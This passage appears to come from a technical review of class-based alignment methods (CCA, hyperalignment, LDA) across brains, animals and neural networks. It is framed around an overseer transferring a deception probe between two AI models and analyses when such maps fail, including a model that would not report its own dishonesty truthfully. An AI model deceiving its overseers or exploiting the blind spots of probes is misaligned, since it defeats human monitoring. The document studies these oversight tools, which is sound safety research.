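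The limit is severe in practice. The eight fMRI datasets that Yousefnezhad and colleagues used for their later method, Supervised Hyperalignment, range from 2 classes and 450 voxels to 12 classes and 17,326 voxels. On fully labelled data, the same-class term would fix one direction in the smallest dataset and at most 11 in the largest.

### What happens to the second axis

In the example, the first person's class sums are (4, 0) for houses and (−4, 0) for bottles, and the second person's are (0, 4) and (0, −4). S therefore has rows (0, 32) and (0, 0). The labels correctly match voxel 1 in the first person to voxel 2 in the second, but the second singular value of S is zero.

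Only two rotations or reflections are consistent with the one fixed direction. One is the true quarter turn. The other is the reflection with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), which sends the first person's response to house 1, (2, 1), to the second person's response to house 2, (1, 2). It also sends house 2 to house 1 and swaps the two bottles. Both maps separate houses from bottles perfectly, so we cannot tell from the labels which one is correct.

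With two voxels, the labels leave only a sign undetermined, but with more dimensions they leave much more. If an overseer aligned two models of width 3,584 using only the labels "honest" and "deceptive", the labels would fix only one direction, and any rotation or reflection of the other 3,583 dimensions would fit equally well. The map would still look complete, because an SVD routine can return a full set of directions, without any warning, even when nearly all the singular values are zero.

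### Three conditions on the limit

The derivation assumes that a stimulus counts as its own neighbour, so the pairs in S include each response paired with the other person's response to the same stimulus. Yousefnezhad and Zhang define α only for pairs of different time points, which leaves this case open. If we set those entries to 0 instead, S loses the paired cross-covariance X₁ᵀX₂. In the example, this leaves rows (0, 16) and (4, 0). S now has two singular values above zero, but the solution wrongly swaps the two houses, because the only same-class pairs left are house 1 with house 2 and bottle 1 with bottle 2. When two people have seen entirely different stimuli, no response has a counterpart, so there are no such entries to set.

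The derivation also assumes that every time point has a label. Most experiments include rest periods, and in the eight datasets the unlabelled time points range from 42 out of 402 to 153 out of 240. If the researcher centres the data with the rest periods included but leaves them out of S and D, the class sums no longer add up to zero. The penalty can then affect the directions, and the limit rises from L − 1 to L, as if rest were one more class.

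The third condition concerns an extra term in the published formula for S. Each entry of S pairs voxel m in one person with voxel n in the other, and Yousefnezhad and Zhang add to it the entry that pairs voxel n with voxel m. They are therefore using S + Sᵀ, which can have up to 2(L − 1) nonzero singular values. The additional directions come from assuming that voxel 5 in one brain is related to voxel 5 in the other. This is roughly true of anatomically matched brains but not of two networks, and the two matrices can't be added if the networks' widths differ. In the example, S + Sᵀ has rows (0, 32) and (32, 0), which also leads to the map that swaps the houses.

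### A template with one row per class

Supervised Hyperalignment replaces the comparisons between pairs of responses with a template. Yousefnezhad and colleagues designed it because the earlier method has to compare stimuli pair by pair and update its template gradually, which is slow on large datasets. The new method solves

minimise Σᵢ ‖KᵢXᵢRᵢ − W‖², subject to Rᵢᵀ((KᵢXᵢ)ᵀKᵢXᵢ + εI)Rᵢ = I

Rᵢ is again person i's map, but the template W has only one row for each class. The small number ε adds ridge regularisation. The labels enter through Kᵢ = Yᵢ(I − γJ), where J is a square matrix of ones. The constant γ is supposed to balance the influence of same-class and different-class responses, and Yousefnezhad and colleagues set it to 1/(2T) for an even balance.

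The method assumes centred data, so γ has no effect. Multiplying J by Xᵢ sums each voxel's responses over time, and those sums are zero, so KᵢXᵢ is just YᵢXᵢ, the class sums. The method is therefore multi-set CCA on L rows per person, and it has the same weakness as CCA on single-vector averages. Everyone's class sums normally span the same space of L − 1 dimensions, so the best template depends only on the number of classes, apart from the effect of the small ridge term. In the example, the template has one useful column, proportional to (1, −1), positive for houses and negative for bottles, and any other two people would have produced the same column.

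The individual brains come in at the next step. The method expands W into a second template, G, with one row for each time point, and fits each person's map by ridge regression:

Rᵢ = (XᵢᵀXᵢ + εI)⁻¹XᵢᵀG

Yousefnezhad and colleagues describe a row of G as the shared response to one particular stimulus, such as a big white house. But their formula builds each row from W and the label alone, so when everyone sees the same sequence of categories, all houses get the same row. If we scale the template so that houses are 1 and bottles are −1, the regression gives the first person's voxels weights of 0.5 and 0. Both houses then map to 1 and both bottles to −1. Local Discriminant Hyperalignment leaves the second axis arbitrary, whereas Supervised Hyperalignment deletes it. Deletion is the safer failure for an overseer because the map doesn't appear to contain information it lacks.

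### The link to linear discriminant analysis

A regression that predicts class codes from brain responses is a linear classifier. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) finds the direction in a single dataset along which the variance between classes is largest relative to the variance within them. *Connections between Canonical Correlation Analysis, Linear Discriminant Analysis, and Optimal Scaling* (Stuetzle, 1993) proves that CCA finds the same direction if the second dataset is the table of class labels. *Optimized Feature Space Learning for Generating Efficient Binary Codes for Image Retrieval* (2020) credits Maurice Bartlett with the first proof, in 1938. If ρ is the canonical correlation between the data and the labels, the ratio of between-class to within-class variation is ρ²/(1 − ρ²), so a correlation of 0.9 gives a ratio of about 4.3.

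Shin and Park extend this to two datasets. After whitening, the same-class term is the product of a factor relating the first dataset to the labels and a factor relating the labels to the second dataset. The weights for the first dataset are therefore combinations of the vectors C₁⁻¹sₖ, which contain nothing from the second. If both sets of class sums span the full L − 1 dimensions, discriminative CCA gives the same directions as running LDA on each dataset separately, up to a rotation among those directions.

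So the labels and the first brain's own responses determine which subspace of the first brain is aligned, and the second brain affects only how the L − 1 axes rotate within that subspace. With two classes there is only one axis, so there is nothing to rotate. Aligning model A with model B on honest and deceptive answers is then the same as training a linear classifier for deception on each model and declaring that the two outputs correspond. A probe trained directly on B is therefore the obvious comparison for any class-based map.

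The LDA version has one advantage over CCA on single-vector averages. It whitens with all of a person's responses, so it gives less weight to directions in which responses to the same class vary a lot. CCA on the averages can't do this because averaging removes that variation.

Sun and Chen (2007) attribute the equivalence with LDA to giving every sample in a class the same label. Such labels don't distinguish a typical sample from one in the region where two classes overlap, so Sun and Chen propose an encoding that reflects such differences.

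### How to fix more of the map

More stimuli per class make the class sums more accurate but add no directions. A better measure of the variation within classes doesn't add any either. Shin and Park improve classification by measuring each response's distance from its nearest neighbours in the same class instead of from the class mean, but their method still yields one fewer pair of directions than there are classes.

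More classes help because each new one can add a direction, unless its average is already a combination of the others. An overseer could split deceptive answers by topic or by type of lie, but someone would then have to label both models' answers with the same finer categories. If every stimulus has its own label, S is the paired cross-covariance X₁ᵀX₂, and class-based alignment becomes paired alignment. Yousefnezhad and colleagues likewise treat ordinary regularised hyperalignment as a special case of their objective.

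A researcher who has some matched stimuli can also use both kinds of information at once. Guo and Wu describe a method called multi-view linear discriminant analysis, which chooses weights a and b for the two datasets to maximise

aᵀB₁a + bᵀB₂b + η aᵀC₁₂b

B₁ and B₂ measure how far apart the class means lie in each dataset, C₁₂ is the paired cross-covariance, and η here is a weight the researcher chooses. The first two terms favour directions that separate the classes. The third can match directions that the labels do not determine, such as the difference between one house and another, but it requires both people to have seen the same houses.

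## How well has class-based alignment worked between brains?

Class-based maps have helped classifiers recognise categories in a new person's brain, in some studies by a wide margin. But most of these studies measured only whether the classifier could tell the classes apart, and a map can pass that test by aligning only a few directions. Some of the tests also leaked information about the right answers into the map.

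### Recognising categories in a new person

Yousefnezhad and Zhang tested Local Discriminant Hyperalignment, which matches every pair of responses with the same label, on four public fMRI datasets with labelled tasks. They held out one person at a time, aligned the other people's responses, and trained a classifier (a support vector machine) on the aligned responses. They fitted the held-out person's responses to the template and tested the classifier on them.

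In the dataset with the most classes, six people looked at pictures of faces, houses, cats, bottles, scissors, shoes, chairs and scrambled patterns. The classifier was right 22.9% of the time after anatomical matching alone, 30.0% after standard hyperalignment and 54.0% after class-based alignment. Guessing among eight equally common classes would give 12.5%. The table shows the accuracy in per cent for all four datasets. It also includes the strongest method that used no labels, joint-SVD hyperalignment, which reduces everyone's data to fewer dimensions before aligning them.

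| Task | People | Classes | Anatomical matching | Standard hyperalignment | Joint-SVD hyperalignment | Class-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures of objects | 6 | 8 | 22.9 | 30.0 | 40.2 | 54.0 |
| Words, objects, consonants, scrambled pictures | 49 | 4 | 38.8 | 43.0 | 59.5 | 74.7 |
| Gambling decisions | 16 | 2 | 71.7 | 81.3 | 90.8 | 94.3 |
| Faces and scrambled pictures | 19 | 2 | 73.3 | 77.9 | 95.6 | 95.1 |

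On the eight kinds of picture, class-based alignment beat standard hyperalignment by 24 points, but joint-SVD hyperalignment gained 10 of those points without using labels. On faces and scrambled pictures, class-based alignment came second by half a point, although its AUC was slightly higher (94.2% against 92.1%).

The gains over the best label-free method were largest with four and eight classes, at about 15 and 14 points. This may be because more classes can determine more directions of the map, up to seven with eight classes but only one with two. It could also be because the two-class tasks left little room for improvement, since the label-free method already scored above 90% on them. The results don't show how much each factor contributed.

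The test procedure may also have favoured the class-based method. Yousefnezhad and Zhang fitted the held-out person's map on the same recording that they then classified. The fit used no labels from that person, but it paired each time point with the same time point in the template. Because everyone saw the categories in the same order, this pairing carried information about which responses belonged to the same category. Every hyperalignment method in the table had this advantage over anatomical matching, and it probably helped most when the template separated the categories sharply, as a class-based template is designed to do. Accuracy was 54.0%, so the pairing did not reveal the category of every response, but how much it contributed is unknown. Haxby and colleagues avoided the problem in 2011 by fitting each person's map on a film and classifying responses to still pictures.

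### A possible circularity in the 2020 test

The problem could be much worse for Supervised Hyperalignment, the later method that builds a template with one row per class. Yousefnezhad and colleagues compared it with ten alternatives on eight datasets and reported "up to 19%" better performance on problems with more than two classes. They again held out one person at a time, but used a linear support vector machine, and they plotted the accuracies without listing them.

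According to the printed equations, the classifier would score almost perfectly whatever the held-out person's brain was doing. The training labels determine the expanded template G, which has one row for each time point. The method then fits the held-out person's recording X to G by ridge regression and classifies the fitted values:

Z = X(XᵀX + εI)⁻¹XᵀG

If X has more voxels than time points, some weighted sum of the voxels can usually reproduce any centred list of numbers with one value per time point. The regression then returns G almost exactly, apart from a constant offset. The method assumes that everyone sees the same stimuli at the same time, so the label for each row of G is also correct for the held-out person.

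We can check this on the two houses and two bottles. Coding houses as 1 and bottles as −1 gives the template (1, 1, −1, −1). Suppose the held-out person has three voxels with the arbitrary responses (3, 1, −5, 1), (−3, 1, −5, 7) and (1, −1, 9, −9). The three sets of responses add up to (1, 1, −1, −1), so the regression gives each voxel a weight of 1 and returns the template. With ε = 0.0001, the value in the published algorithm, the output differs from the template by less than 0.001. Any other three centred voxels would give the same result with different weights, as long as none was a combination of the other two. If this person had seen the bottles first, the output would still be (1, 1, −1, −1), and the classifier would be wrong about all four pictures.

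Yousefnezhad and colleagues list more voxels than time points for all eight datasets. They scale every voxel to a variance of 1, so the nonzero eigenvalues of XᵀX average about the number of voxels. The regularisation adds only 0.0001 to these eigenvalues, which is too little to change the argument.

This is an interpretation of the equations, and the reported results don't fit it well. If Supervised Hyperalignment scored close to 100%, its lead of at most 19 points would mean the best rival scored above 80% on every multi-class problem. In 2016 the best methods reached 54.0% on the eight kinds of picture and 74.7% on the four-class task. The later study processed the scans differently and included newer rivals, so its scores could be higher, but such a large increase would be surprising.

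The code may also differ from the equations in ways that remove the problem:

- The listed time points may cover only one run of the scanner. The film experiments use up to 2,000 time points from a dataset listed with 451. The dataset of faces and scrambled pictures has nine runs per person, so joining them would give 1,890 time points for 524 voxels, too many for the voxels to reproduce the template exactly. The dataset with eight kinds of picture would still have more voxels than time points, at about 1,450 time points for 1,963 voxels.
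- The code may keep only a few directions of X when it computes the projection. Yousefnezhad and colleagues describe such a reduction for the class sums, with as many directions as there are classes, although they set the number of aligned features to the smaller of the number of voxels and the number of time points.

The film experiments fit the circular reading but don't confirm it. Supervised Hyperalignment had its clearest advantage when the researchers used few time points, which is when the voxels can most easily reproduce the template. But the 2016 method showed the same pattern, and labels might help more when data are scarce. Running the published code with the held-out person's recording replaced by random numbers would test this directly. Accuracy should fall to chance, and if it stayed high, it would be coming from the template.

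Yousefnezhad and colleagues also measured how strongly different people's responses correlated after alignment. Supervised Hyperalignment gave the highest correlations between different stimuli of the same category, and only the two class-based methods produced negative correlations between categories. But they computed these correlations on the data used to fit the maps, so the result shows that the optimisation worked but not whether the maps generalise.

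### Matching movements across monkeys and mice

The strongest evidence for alignment by condition comes from studies of movement. In *Preserved neural dynamics across animals performing similar behaviour*, Safaie, Chang and colleagues (2023) recorded from the motor cortex of three monkeys as they moved a handle from the centre of a workspace to one of eight targets. The researchers reduced each session's recording to ten principal components, which explained about 60% of the variance, and ran CCA on pairs of sessions from different monkeys.

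They matched trials by target without averaging them, so each row paired the same moment in two different movements towards the same target. This is class-based pairing with a shared timeline. With eight targets, 15 trials per target and 15 time bins per trial, CCA had about 1,800 rows and only ten columns per animal, so high correlations were not guaranteed.

For each of the 126 pairs of sessions, Safaie and colleagues summarised the match by averaging the four highest correlations. These averages were nearly as high as those between two sets of trials from the same monkey, and far above two lower bounds. The researchers got one bound by shuffling the targets and taking windows of time at random from the recording, and the other by generating artificial data with the same covariances as the real recordings.

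The shuffled-target control changes both the labels and the timing, so it doesn't show how much the labels contribute. To test the targets without the time course, Safaie and colleagues averaged each trial's activity over time and fitted CCA to the averages, which aligned well. But when they applied the same maps to the full time courses, the correlations were much lower than with maps fitted on the full time courses. The maps fitted on the averages therefore missed much of the activity that the monkeys shared.

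Safaie and colleagues also tried a less orderly task, in which monkeys reached for a series of random positions. To create classes, they grouped the reaches by starting position and direction, and found up to 29 kinds of movement that two monkeys had in common. The correlations remained high across ten pairs of sessions, and fell when the researchers shuffled the conditions. But they had discarded pairs of movements that didn't match closely, so movements with the same label were nearly identical, while a label such as "deceptive" covers far more varied behaviour.

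The aligned activity also carried detailed information about movement. Safaie and colleagues trained a recurrent network to predict one monkey's hand position from its aligned activity, then applied the network to another monkey. It did almost as well as a decoder trained on the second monkey, although the difference was statistically significant. To rule out the kind of circularity that may affect the 2020 fMRI study, they repeated the test with separate trials for fitting the alignment, training the decoder and testing it. The accuracy barely changed.

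The alignment worked even before the monkeys moved. In 72 comparisons between two monkeys, a classifier trained on one monkey's planning activity predicted the other's intended target nearly as well as a classifier trained on the other's own activity. Predicting an intended target is somewhat closer to an overseer's problem than predicting the movement itself, because the relevant state is internal and has not yet produced any behaviour.

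In four mice that reached for a joystick in one of two positions, CCA again found shared activity, but the correlations were lower than in the monkeys. The mice also moved less consistently. Across both species, pairs of sessions with more similar movements had better-aligned activity.

However, similar behaviour does not guarantee that CCA can align two networks' activity. Safaie and colleagues trained recurrent networks of 300 units to perform the monkeys' task, then trained others with an added penalty for high canonical correlations with the first set. The penalised networks produced nearly the same movements, but CCA could no longer align their activity well. Safaie and colleagues conclude that animals of one species align because their brains develop under the same constraints. Two AI models could therefore be much harder to align than two monkeys' brains, even if the models give the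 same answers.

### Combining speech recordings from several patients

Spalding and colleagues report in *Nature Communications* (July 2026) that, after alignment with CCA, speech decoders trained on data from several patients performed better than decoders trained on data from one patient. The study's 2025 preprint reports the same advantage in accuracy.

Duke University School of Medicine's *A new path for brain-to-speech tech* quotes Greg Cogan, one of the study's leaders, as saying that a working decoder needed "as little as five minutes" of the new patient's recordings when the researchers added aligned data from other patients. Those five minutes still have to provide labelled examples, so the equivalent for an overseer would be a small labelled set from model B and a large one from model A.

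Methods other than CCA can pool such data. *Cross-subject decoding of human neural data for speech Brain Computer Interfaces* describes a decoder trained jointly on the two largest datasets from electrodes inside the cortex. The decoder brings the activity into a shared space using a separate linear map and offset for each dataset and recording day. It matches or beats decoders trained on one person.

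### Higher accuracy without a closer match

A decoder can become more accurate on new people even if alignment doesn't make the arrangement of the classes more similar between people. Suppose the first person's responses to imagined movements of the left hand, right hand and feet are 10, 12 and 17, while the second person's are 0, 5 and 7. A classifier with boundaries halfway between the first person's responses, at 11 and 14.5, would label all three of the second person's responses "left hand".

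Subtracting each person's mean changes the responses to (−3, −1, 4) and (−4, 1, 3), and moves the boundaries to −2 and 1.5. The classifier now labels all three of the second person's responses correctly, up from one. But the distances between conditions have not changed. The first person's right-hand response is still closer to their left-hand response, while the second person's is still closer to their feet response.

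In *Alignment De-Identifies Without Aligning*, Notaro, Rossato and Puthusserypady (2026) found the same pattern in electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity from the scalp. They used data from 38 people, in three groups, who imagined movements, and represented each trial by the covariances among eight electrodes. They then recentred each person's data with a linear map that turns that person's average covariance matrix into the identity. This is close to the whitening step of CCA and uses no class labels.

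Before recentring, a classifier trained to identify which of 19 people had produced a trial was right 95.9% of the time in the main dataset. After recentring, it was right 5.4% of the time, compared with 5.3% for guessing. In the other two groups, accuracy fell from about 98% to below chance.

Notaro and colleagues measured how each person's brain organised the movements by computing the distances between the average covariance matrices for different movements. Recentring changed these distances only by rounding error (less than 10⁻¹³), because the distance measure gives the same result after any invertible linear map of a person's electrodes. This includes Procrustes rotations and invertible maps from CCA. Notaro and colleagues therefore attribute the unchanged distances to the measure and don't treat them as evidence about alignment.

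They repeated the comparison with another distance measure that lacks this guarantee, and the average correlation between people's patterns of distances barely changed, from 0.234 to 0.236. The evidence on this point comes mainly from one group, because the two public datasets had too few people and movements for a reliable estimate.

Recentring nevertheless improved decoding. In one public dataset with four movements, it raised a simple classifier's accuracy on new people from 31.8% to 45.3%, and in another dataset from 35.4% to 42.5%. A classifier that applies the same boundaries to everyone benefits when people's data have the same centre and scale, even if the arrangement of the classes still differs.

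Notaro and colleagues also tried to make the arrangements more alike by training a network with an extra reward for similarity between people. On held-out data, agreement between people fell from 0.153 to 0.135. The gap between this agreement and the estimated limit set by noise shrank, but only because the limit fell further. An overseer who tracked only that gap would have mistaken noisier representations for better alignment.

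If aligning two models made a transferred probe more accurate, the reason would be similarly ambiguous. The alignment might have matched the models' internal organisation or just corrected differences in their offsets and scales. Comparing it with simple recentring would help to distinguish the two.

### Identifying individual images

Two studies from 2026 tested alignment on individual inputs, using the Natural Scenes Dataset. It contains fMRI responses from eight people who each saw up to 10,000 photographs, most of which the others didn't see. In *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026) first trained an encoder for each person, a network that turned brain responses into shorter lists of numbers called embeddings. It learned to produce similar embeddings each time the person saw the same image. They then mapped embeddings from one person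 to another and searched for the matching image among 515 held-out images.

| Map between two people | Information used to fit it | Correct image ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | Paired images | 88.6% |
| CCA | Paired images | 88.2% |
| Procrustes rotation | Paired images | 88.2% |
| Ordinary linear regression | Paired images | 77.2% |
| Procrustes rotation | Unpaired images | 78.0% |

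Chance is about 0.2%. With up to 485 paired images for fitting, CCA and Procrustes did equally well, and ridge regression was barely better. Ordinary regression was 11 points worse than ridge, so regularisation matters a lot with so few pairs.

In another experiment, Marcos-Manchón and colleagues used a multi-set version of CCA to find what a person's responses to repeated viewings had in common. It identified the right image 60% of the time, compared with 19% for PCA. But the pattern of distances between images correlated only 0.21 from one viewing to the next, compared with 0.27 for PCA. Their full encoder reached 82% and 0.53. A method can therefore match individual items better without better preserving the distances between them. CCA's rescaling of weak directions may explain why it matched images better than PCA.

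Papathanasiou, Achterberg and colleagues (2026), in *Task-guided cross-subject latent alignment*, obtained much lower scores with the older methods. They fitted Procrustes and the shared response model on 872 images that everyone had seen, then tested them on 128 others that four people had seen. The correct image came first 18.4% of the time with Procrustes and 21.8% with the shared response model (chance is 0.8%). Their own method reached 46.2%. It trains an encoder for each person, whose output must predict how an image-recognition network responds to the images that person saw, so different people can see different images.

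This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method, because the new method trained on thousands of images per person and the older ones could use only the 872 shared images. The gap between the two studies also suggests that how the data is prepared matters more than the choice between CCA and Procrustes. In one study, Procrustes found the right image among 515 candidates 88.2% of the time, using embeddings from an encoder trained to ignore differences between repeated viewings. In the other, it found the right image among 128 candidates 18.4% of the time, using 32 principal components of the brain responses.

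Papathanasiou and colleagues also tested how well a classifier trained on three people's responses could use the fourth person's responses to recognise the categories of objects in the images. Balanced accuracy was 83.3% with their method, 75.8% with the shared response model and 75.4% with Procrustes. The methods look fairly close on this measure, although theirs identified individual images more than twice as often.

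Neither study fitted a map on class labels, but the last row of the table shows a rotation that recovered most individual matches without labels or any images in common between people. To fit it, Marcos-Manchón and colleagues grouped each person's embeddings into clusters and matched the clusters by how similar they were to one another. They used the matches to estimate a rotation, then refined it by repeatedly pairing nearby embeddings. Combining the rotations for all eight people into one shared space raised the accuracy from 78% to 82%. The method depends on the two sets of embeddings having nearly the same geometry, and Marcos-Manchón and colleagues caution that the encoders' shared design and training objective may have contributed to that similarity.

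## Do separately trained networks have features that a linear map can match?

Separately trained networks with the same architecture and training data often have features that a linear map can match, at least near the output. Some of the most direct evidence comes from *Shared Representational Geometry Across Neural Networks* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2018), which applied the shared response model, a method designed for fMRI, to 40 image classifiers. The researchers trained ten small convolutional networks (ConvNets) and ten deeper networks called ResNet18 on each of two sets of labelled images, CIFAR10 (ten classes) and CIFAR100 (a hundred classes). They fitted the shared response model to the networks' responses to new images and tested it on further images. In the last layer before the output, the shared features explained 91% of the variance in the ConvNets trained on CIFAR10 and 89%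 in those trained on CIFAR100. The figures were lower in the ConvNets' earlier layers and in ResNet18.

The shared response model can rotate the shared features into each network's coordinates but can't stretch them. Lu and colleagues prove when rotation is enough for a perfect fit. Let X₁ and X₂ hold two networks' responses to the same images, with one row per image and every row scaled to the same length. X₁X₁ᵀ gives the similarity between every pair of images in the first network. If the two networks have identical similarity matrices, the SVDs of X₁ and X₂ normally differ only in their last factor, so X₁ = SW₁ᵀ and X₂ = SW₂ᵀ with the same S. Conversely, if both equations hold, both similarity matrices equal SSᵀ. A perfect fit therefore means that any two images are as similar in one network as they are in the other.

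A poor fit doesn't rule out a linear map, because one that also stretches some directions might fit well. Lu and colleagues suggest that networks with more capacity, such as ResNet18, may learn qualitatively different representations. But the variance explained would also fall if the ResNets differed only by a stretch.

Networks can also differ in ways that matter to an overseer despite a good fit. A feature with little variance could lie entirely in the 9% of the variance that the shared features left unexplained. A classifier's last layer has to make the classes easy to separate, so the ConvNets could share much of their variance because their class means are arranged similarly, even if they represent individual images within a class differently. Lu and colleagues also compared the networks' similarity matrices, but similarly arranged class means could make those matrices match too.

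### Similarity scores and usable maps

Most researchers who apply CCA to networks want to score how similar two networks are, and don't need the map. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) surveys this work. In 2017 Raghu and colleagues introduced SVCCA, which runs PCA on each network's activations before CCA to reduce the effect of noise. In 2018 Morcos and colleagues introduced projection-weighted CCA, which gives more weight to the correlations that account for more of the activations. Using these scores, researchers found that a network's lower layers settle early in training, and that networks that generalise well resemble one another more than networks that overfit do.

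Kornblith and colleagues objected in 2019 that a score should ignore rotations but register stretching, whereas CCA ignores both. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, summarise their two reasons. The relative scale of activations matters for the task, and rotating the activations leaves the course of training unchanged, while an arbitrary linear map does not. Kornblith and colleagues' alternative, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the two networks' similarity matrices. For centred data, the linear version is

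CKA = ‖X₁ᵀX₂‖² / (‖X₁ᵀX₁‖ · ‖X₂ᵀX₂‖)

where ‖·‖² is again the sum of squared entries. In the earlier example with four pictures, each person had a shared signal with a variance of 2 and private variation with a variance of 18. If the same pattern held over many more pictures, the canonical correlations would still be 1 and 0, with an average of 0.5, but CKA would be only 0.01.

The objection applies more to similarity scores than to maps. An overseer can transfer a probe through any invertible linear map, including one that stretches, so a weak shared signal is still useful if there is enough data to find it. CKA provides no map, while CCA does, but an overseer can't tell from an average CCA correlation of 0.5 whether the deception direction is among the parts that match.

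Model stitching tests a fitted map between two networks by passing the output of one network's early layers through the map into the other's later layers, then checking whether the combined network still does its task. Lu, Wang and colleagues cite two such studies from 2021. Csiszárik and colleagues used a single linear map with an offset to closely match the inner layers of convolutional networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Bansal and colleagues stitched together networks that had the same structure but were trained in different ways, and lost little performance.

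Merging two networks by averaging their weights also requires a map, because the average makes sense only if the units correspond. A common approach pairs each unit in one network with a single unit in the other. *Harmony in Diversity* (2024) points out that a unit may correlate highly with several units in the other network, and one-to-one matching ignores all but one of them. It proposes CCA instead, which can match weighted sums of units. However, unlike reordering hidden units, mixing them generally changes the network's function.

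### Why identical outputs imply a linear map

Classifiers and language models usually end with the same calculation. The network turns the input x into a last-layer activation f(x) of M numbers, and each possible output y, such as a class or a next token, has its own vector g(y). The probability of y is proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)). Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that if two such models give the same probabilities for every input, an invertible linear map relates their last-layer activations, provided the outputs are varied enough. The proof takes four steps:

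1. Choose a reference output y₀. The logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of y and y₀ is f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)).
2. If models A and B give the same probabilities, this number is the same in both models for every x and y.
3. Choose M other outputs, and make the differences g(y) − g(y₀) the columns of a matrix L_A for model A and L_B for model B. Step 2 then becomes L_Aᵀf_A(x) = L_Bᵀf_B(x).
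4. If both matrices are invertible, f_B(x) = (L_Bᵀ)⁻¹L_Aᵀf_A(x). The matrix in front of f_A(x) is the same for every input.

Step 4 needs M linearly independent differences, so the models must have at least M + 1 possible outputs. Class-based alignment has a similar limit, since L labels fix at most L − 1 directions. OpenAI's early language model GPT-2 has enough outputs, with about 50,000 tokens and a width of at most a few thousand. A ten-class image classifier has enough for only nine directions. Unlike a class label, a model's output gives a probability for every token, so it can also distinguish inputs within a class.

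The theorem covers only the last layer, so it does not apply to a deception probe at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. Nielsen and colleagues describe extending it to earlier layers as an open problem.

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) extended the result to models of different widths and dropped the requirement for varied outputs. Without that requirement, the linear map covers only the part of the activation that can affect the output. For example, suppose a model's activations have three dimensions, but the differences between its output vectors all lie in a plane. The component perpendicular to the plane never changes any probability, so it can differ in any way between two models with identical outputs, and a linear map may not match it.

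Marconato and colleagues also proved that, under suitable conditions, certain linear properties hold either in all models with the same outputs or in none. For example, suppose we append the question "Is the text written in English?" to each text. If a linear boundary in one model separates the texts for which it would answer "yes" from those for which it would answer "no", the other models with the same outputs have such a boundary too. This may not help with deception, because a deceptive model might not truthfully answer a question about its own honesty.

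Real models never have exactly the same outputs, but Roeder and colleagues still found the expected pattern when they ran about 2,000 sentences through four sizes of GPT-2. They compared layers with SVCCA, keeping between 16 and 768 components, and the last layers correlated much more strongly than three earlier layers did. In experiments with image patches, similarity rose with the amount of training data and with the number of hidden units, which ranged from 64 to 8,192. Unlike the shared response model, SVCCA allows stretching, which may explain why the figures for ResNet18 were lower.

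### When the outputs are only similar

Nielsen and colleagues asked in 2025 whether two models with nearly equal outputs must have representations that are nearly linearly related. They measured the difference between outputs by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which standard training reduces and which is zero when two models give the same probabilities. They proved that a small KL divergence does not guarantee that the representations are nearly linearly related.

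Nielsen and colleagues start with a classifier whose activations form one cluster per class, with each cluster closest in direction to the vector for its own label. They then build a second model with the same clusters and label vectors, assigned to the classes in a different order. Both models label every input correctly, but in general no linear map turns one arrangement into the other. Lengthening the label vectors makes both models more certain, which brings their probabilities closer together without changing the activations. When they increased the length from 3 to 18 in a simulation, the KL divergence between the models' probabilities fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation never rose above 0.001.

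Two ResNet18 networks trained separately on CIFAR-10 with two-dimensional activations gave a similar result. Trucks lay between cars and ships in one network, and between cars and horses in the other. The test losses were almost equal (1.19 and 1.18), but the mean canonical correlation was 0.55. This is weaker evidence than the simulation because the networks' outputs were not close (the KL divergence was about 1.1). Limiting the activations to two dimensions also forces the ten clusters into an artificial order. In a synthetic task, wider networks had more similar outputs and more similar representations.

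A different measure of closeness does give a guarantee. The logits are the scores f(x)·g(y) from which a model computes its probabilities. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, define d² as the average squared distance between two models' logits, after centring them for each input, and prove that

mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − d²/(Mμ)

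Here M is the width of the last layer and μ is the variance of the first model's logits in the weakest of the M directions they occupy. KL divergence gives little weight to outputs that both models consider very unlikely, but logit distance counts them all equally. If every output has a probability of at least τ, KL divergence does limit the logit distance:

d² ≤ (4(log τ)²/τ) · KL

But the limit is too loose to be useful. With 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,000, so the KL divergence is multiplied by at least 23 million.

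The difference matters in distillation, where developers train a student model to reproduce a teacher's outputs. Nielsen and colleagues trained a teacher to sort bird pictures into 33 classes, so that a linear classifier could also predict one of 33 attributes, such as crest colour, from its activations. They then trained students to minimise either the KL divergence or a version of the logit distance.

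| Model | Accuracy on classes | Accuracy on attributes | Mean canonical correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 91% | 92% | – |
| Student, KL divergence | 93% | 6% | 0.42 |
| Student, absolute logit differences | 92% | 75% | 0.99 |
| Student, squared logit differences | 92% | 72% | 0.99 |

Guessing the attribute would give about 3%. The first student classified birds slightly better than its teacher, but a linear classifier could barely predict the attributes from the student's activations, so no linear map could make the teacher's attribute probe work on this student.

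Nielsen and colleagues have not tested this on language models. They acknowledge that other researchers have found linearly similar representations after ordinary training, which reduces a quantity closely related to KL divergence. Something other than similar outputs, such as what happens early in training, may therefore produce the similarity.

### Do capable models converge?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that networks come to represent the world in the same way as they grow more capable, even when some learn from pictures and others from text. As evidence, they ran pictures through vision models and the pictures' captions through language models, and found that larger models scored higher on similarity. If the hypothesis is true, maps between models should get better as models improve.

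Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger models also get higher scores by chance, because they are wider and deeper. If two unrelated networks have d₁ and d₂ uncorrelated units, each with a variance of 1, the squared entries of their cross-covariance matrix for N inputs add up to d₁d₂/(N − 1) on average. Wider networks therefore seem more similar on CKA, for much the same reason that CCA finds perfect correlations when there are too few samples. Depth raises scores because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances to get a high score by luck.

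They correct the score with a permutation test that shuffles the captions and repeats the search for the best match between layers after each shuffle. If s is the raw score and t is the threshold that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, the corrected score is (s − t)/(1 − t), or zero if s is below t. For example, a raw score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes 0.17.

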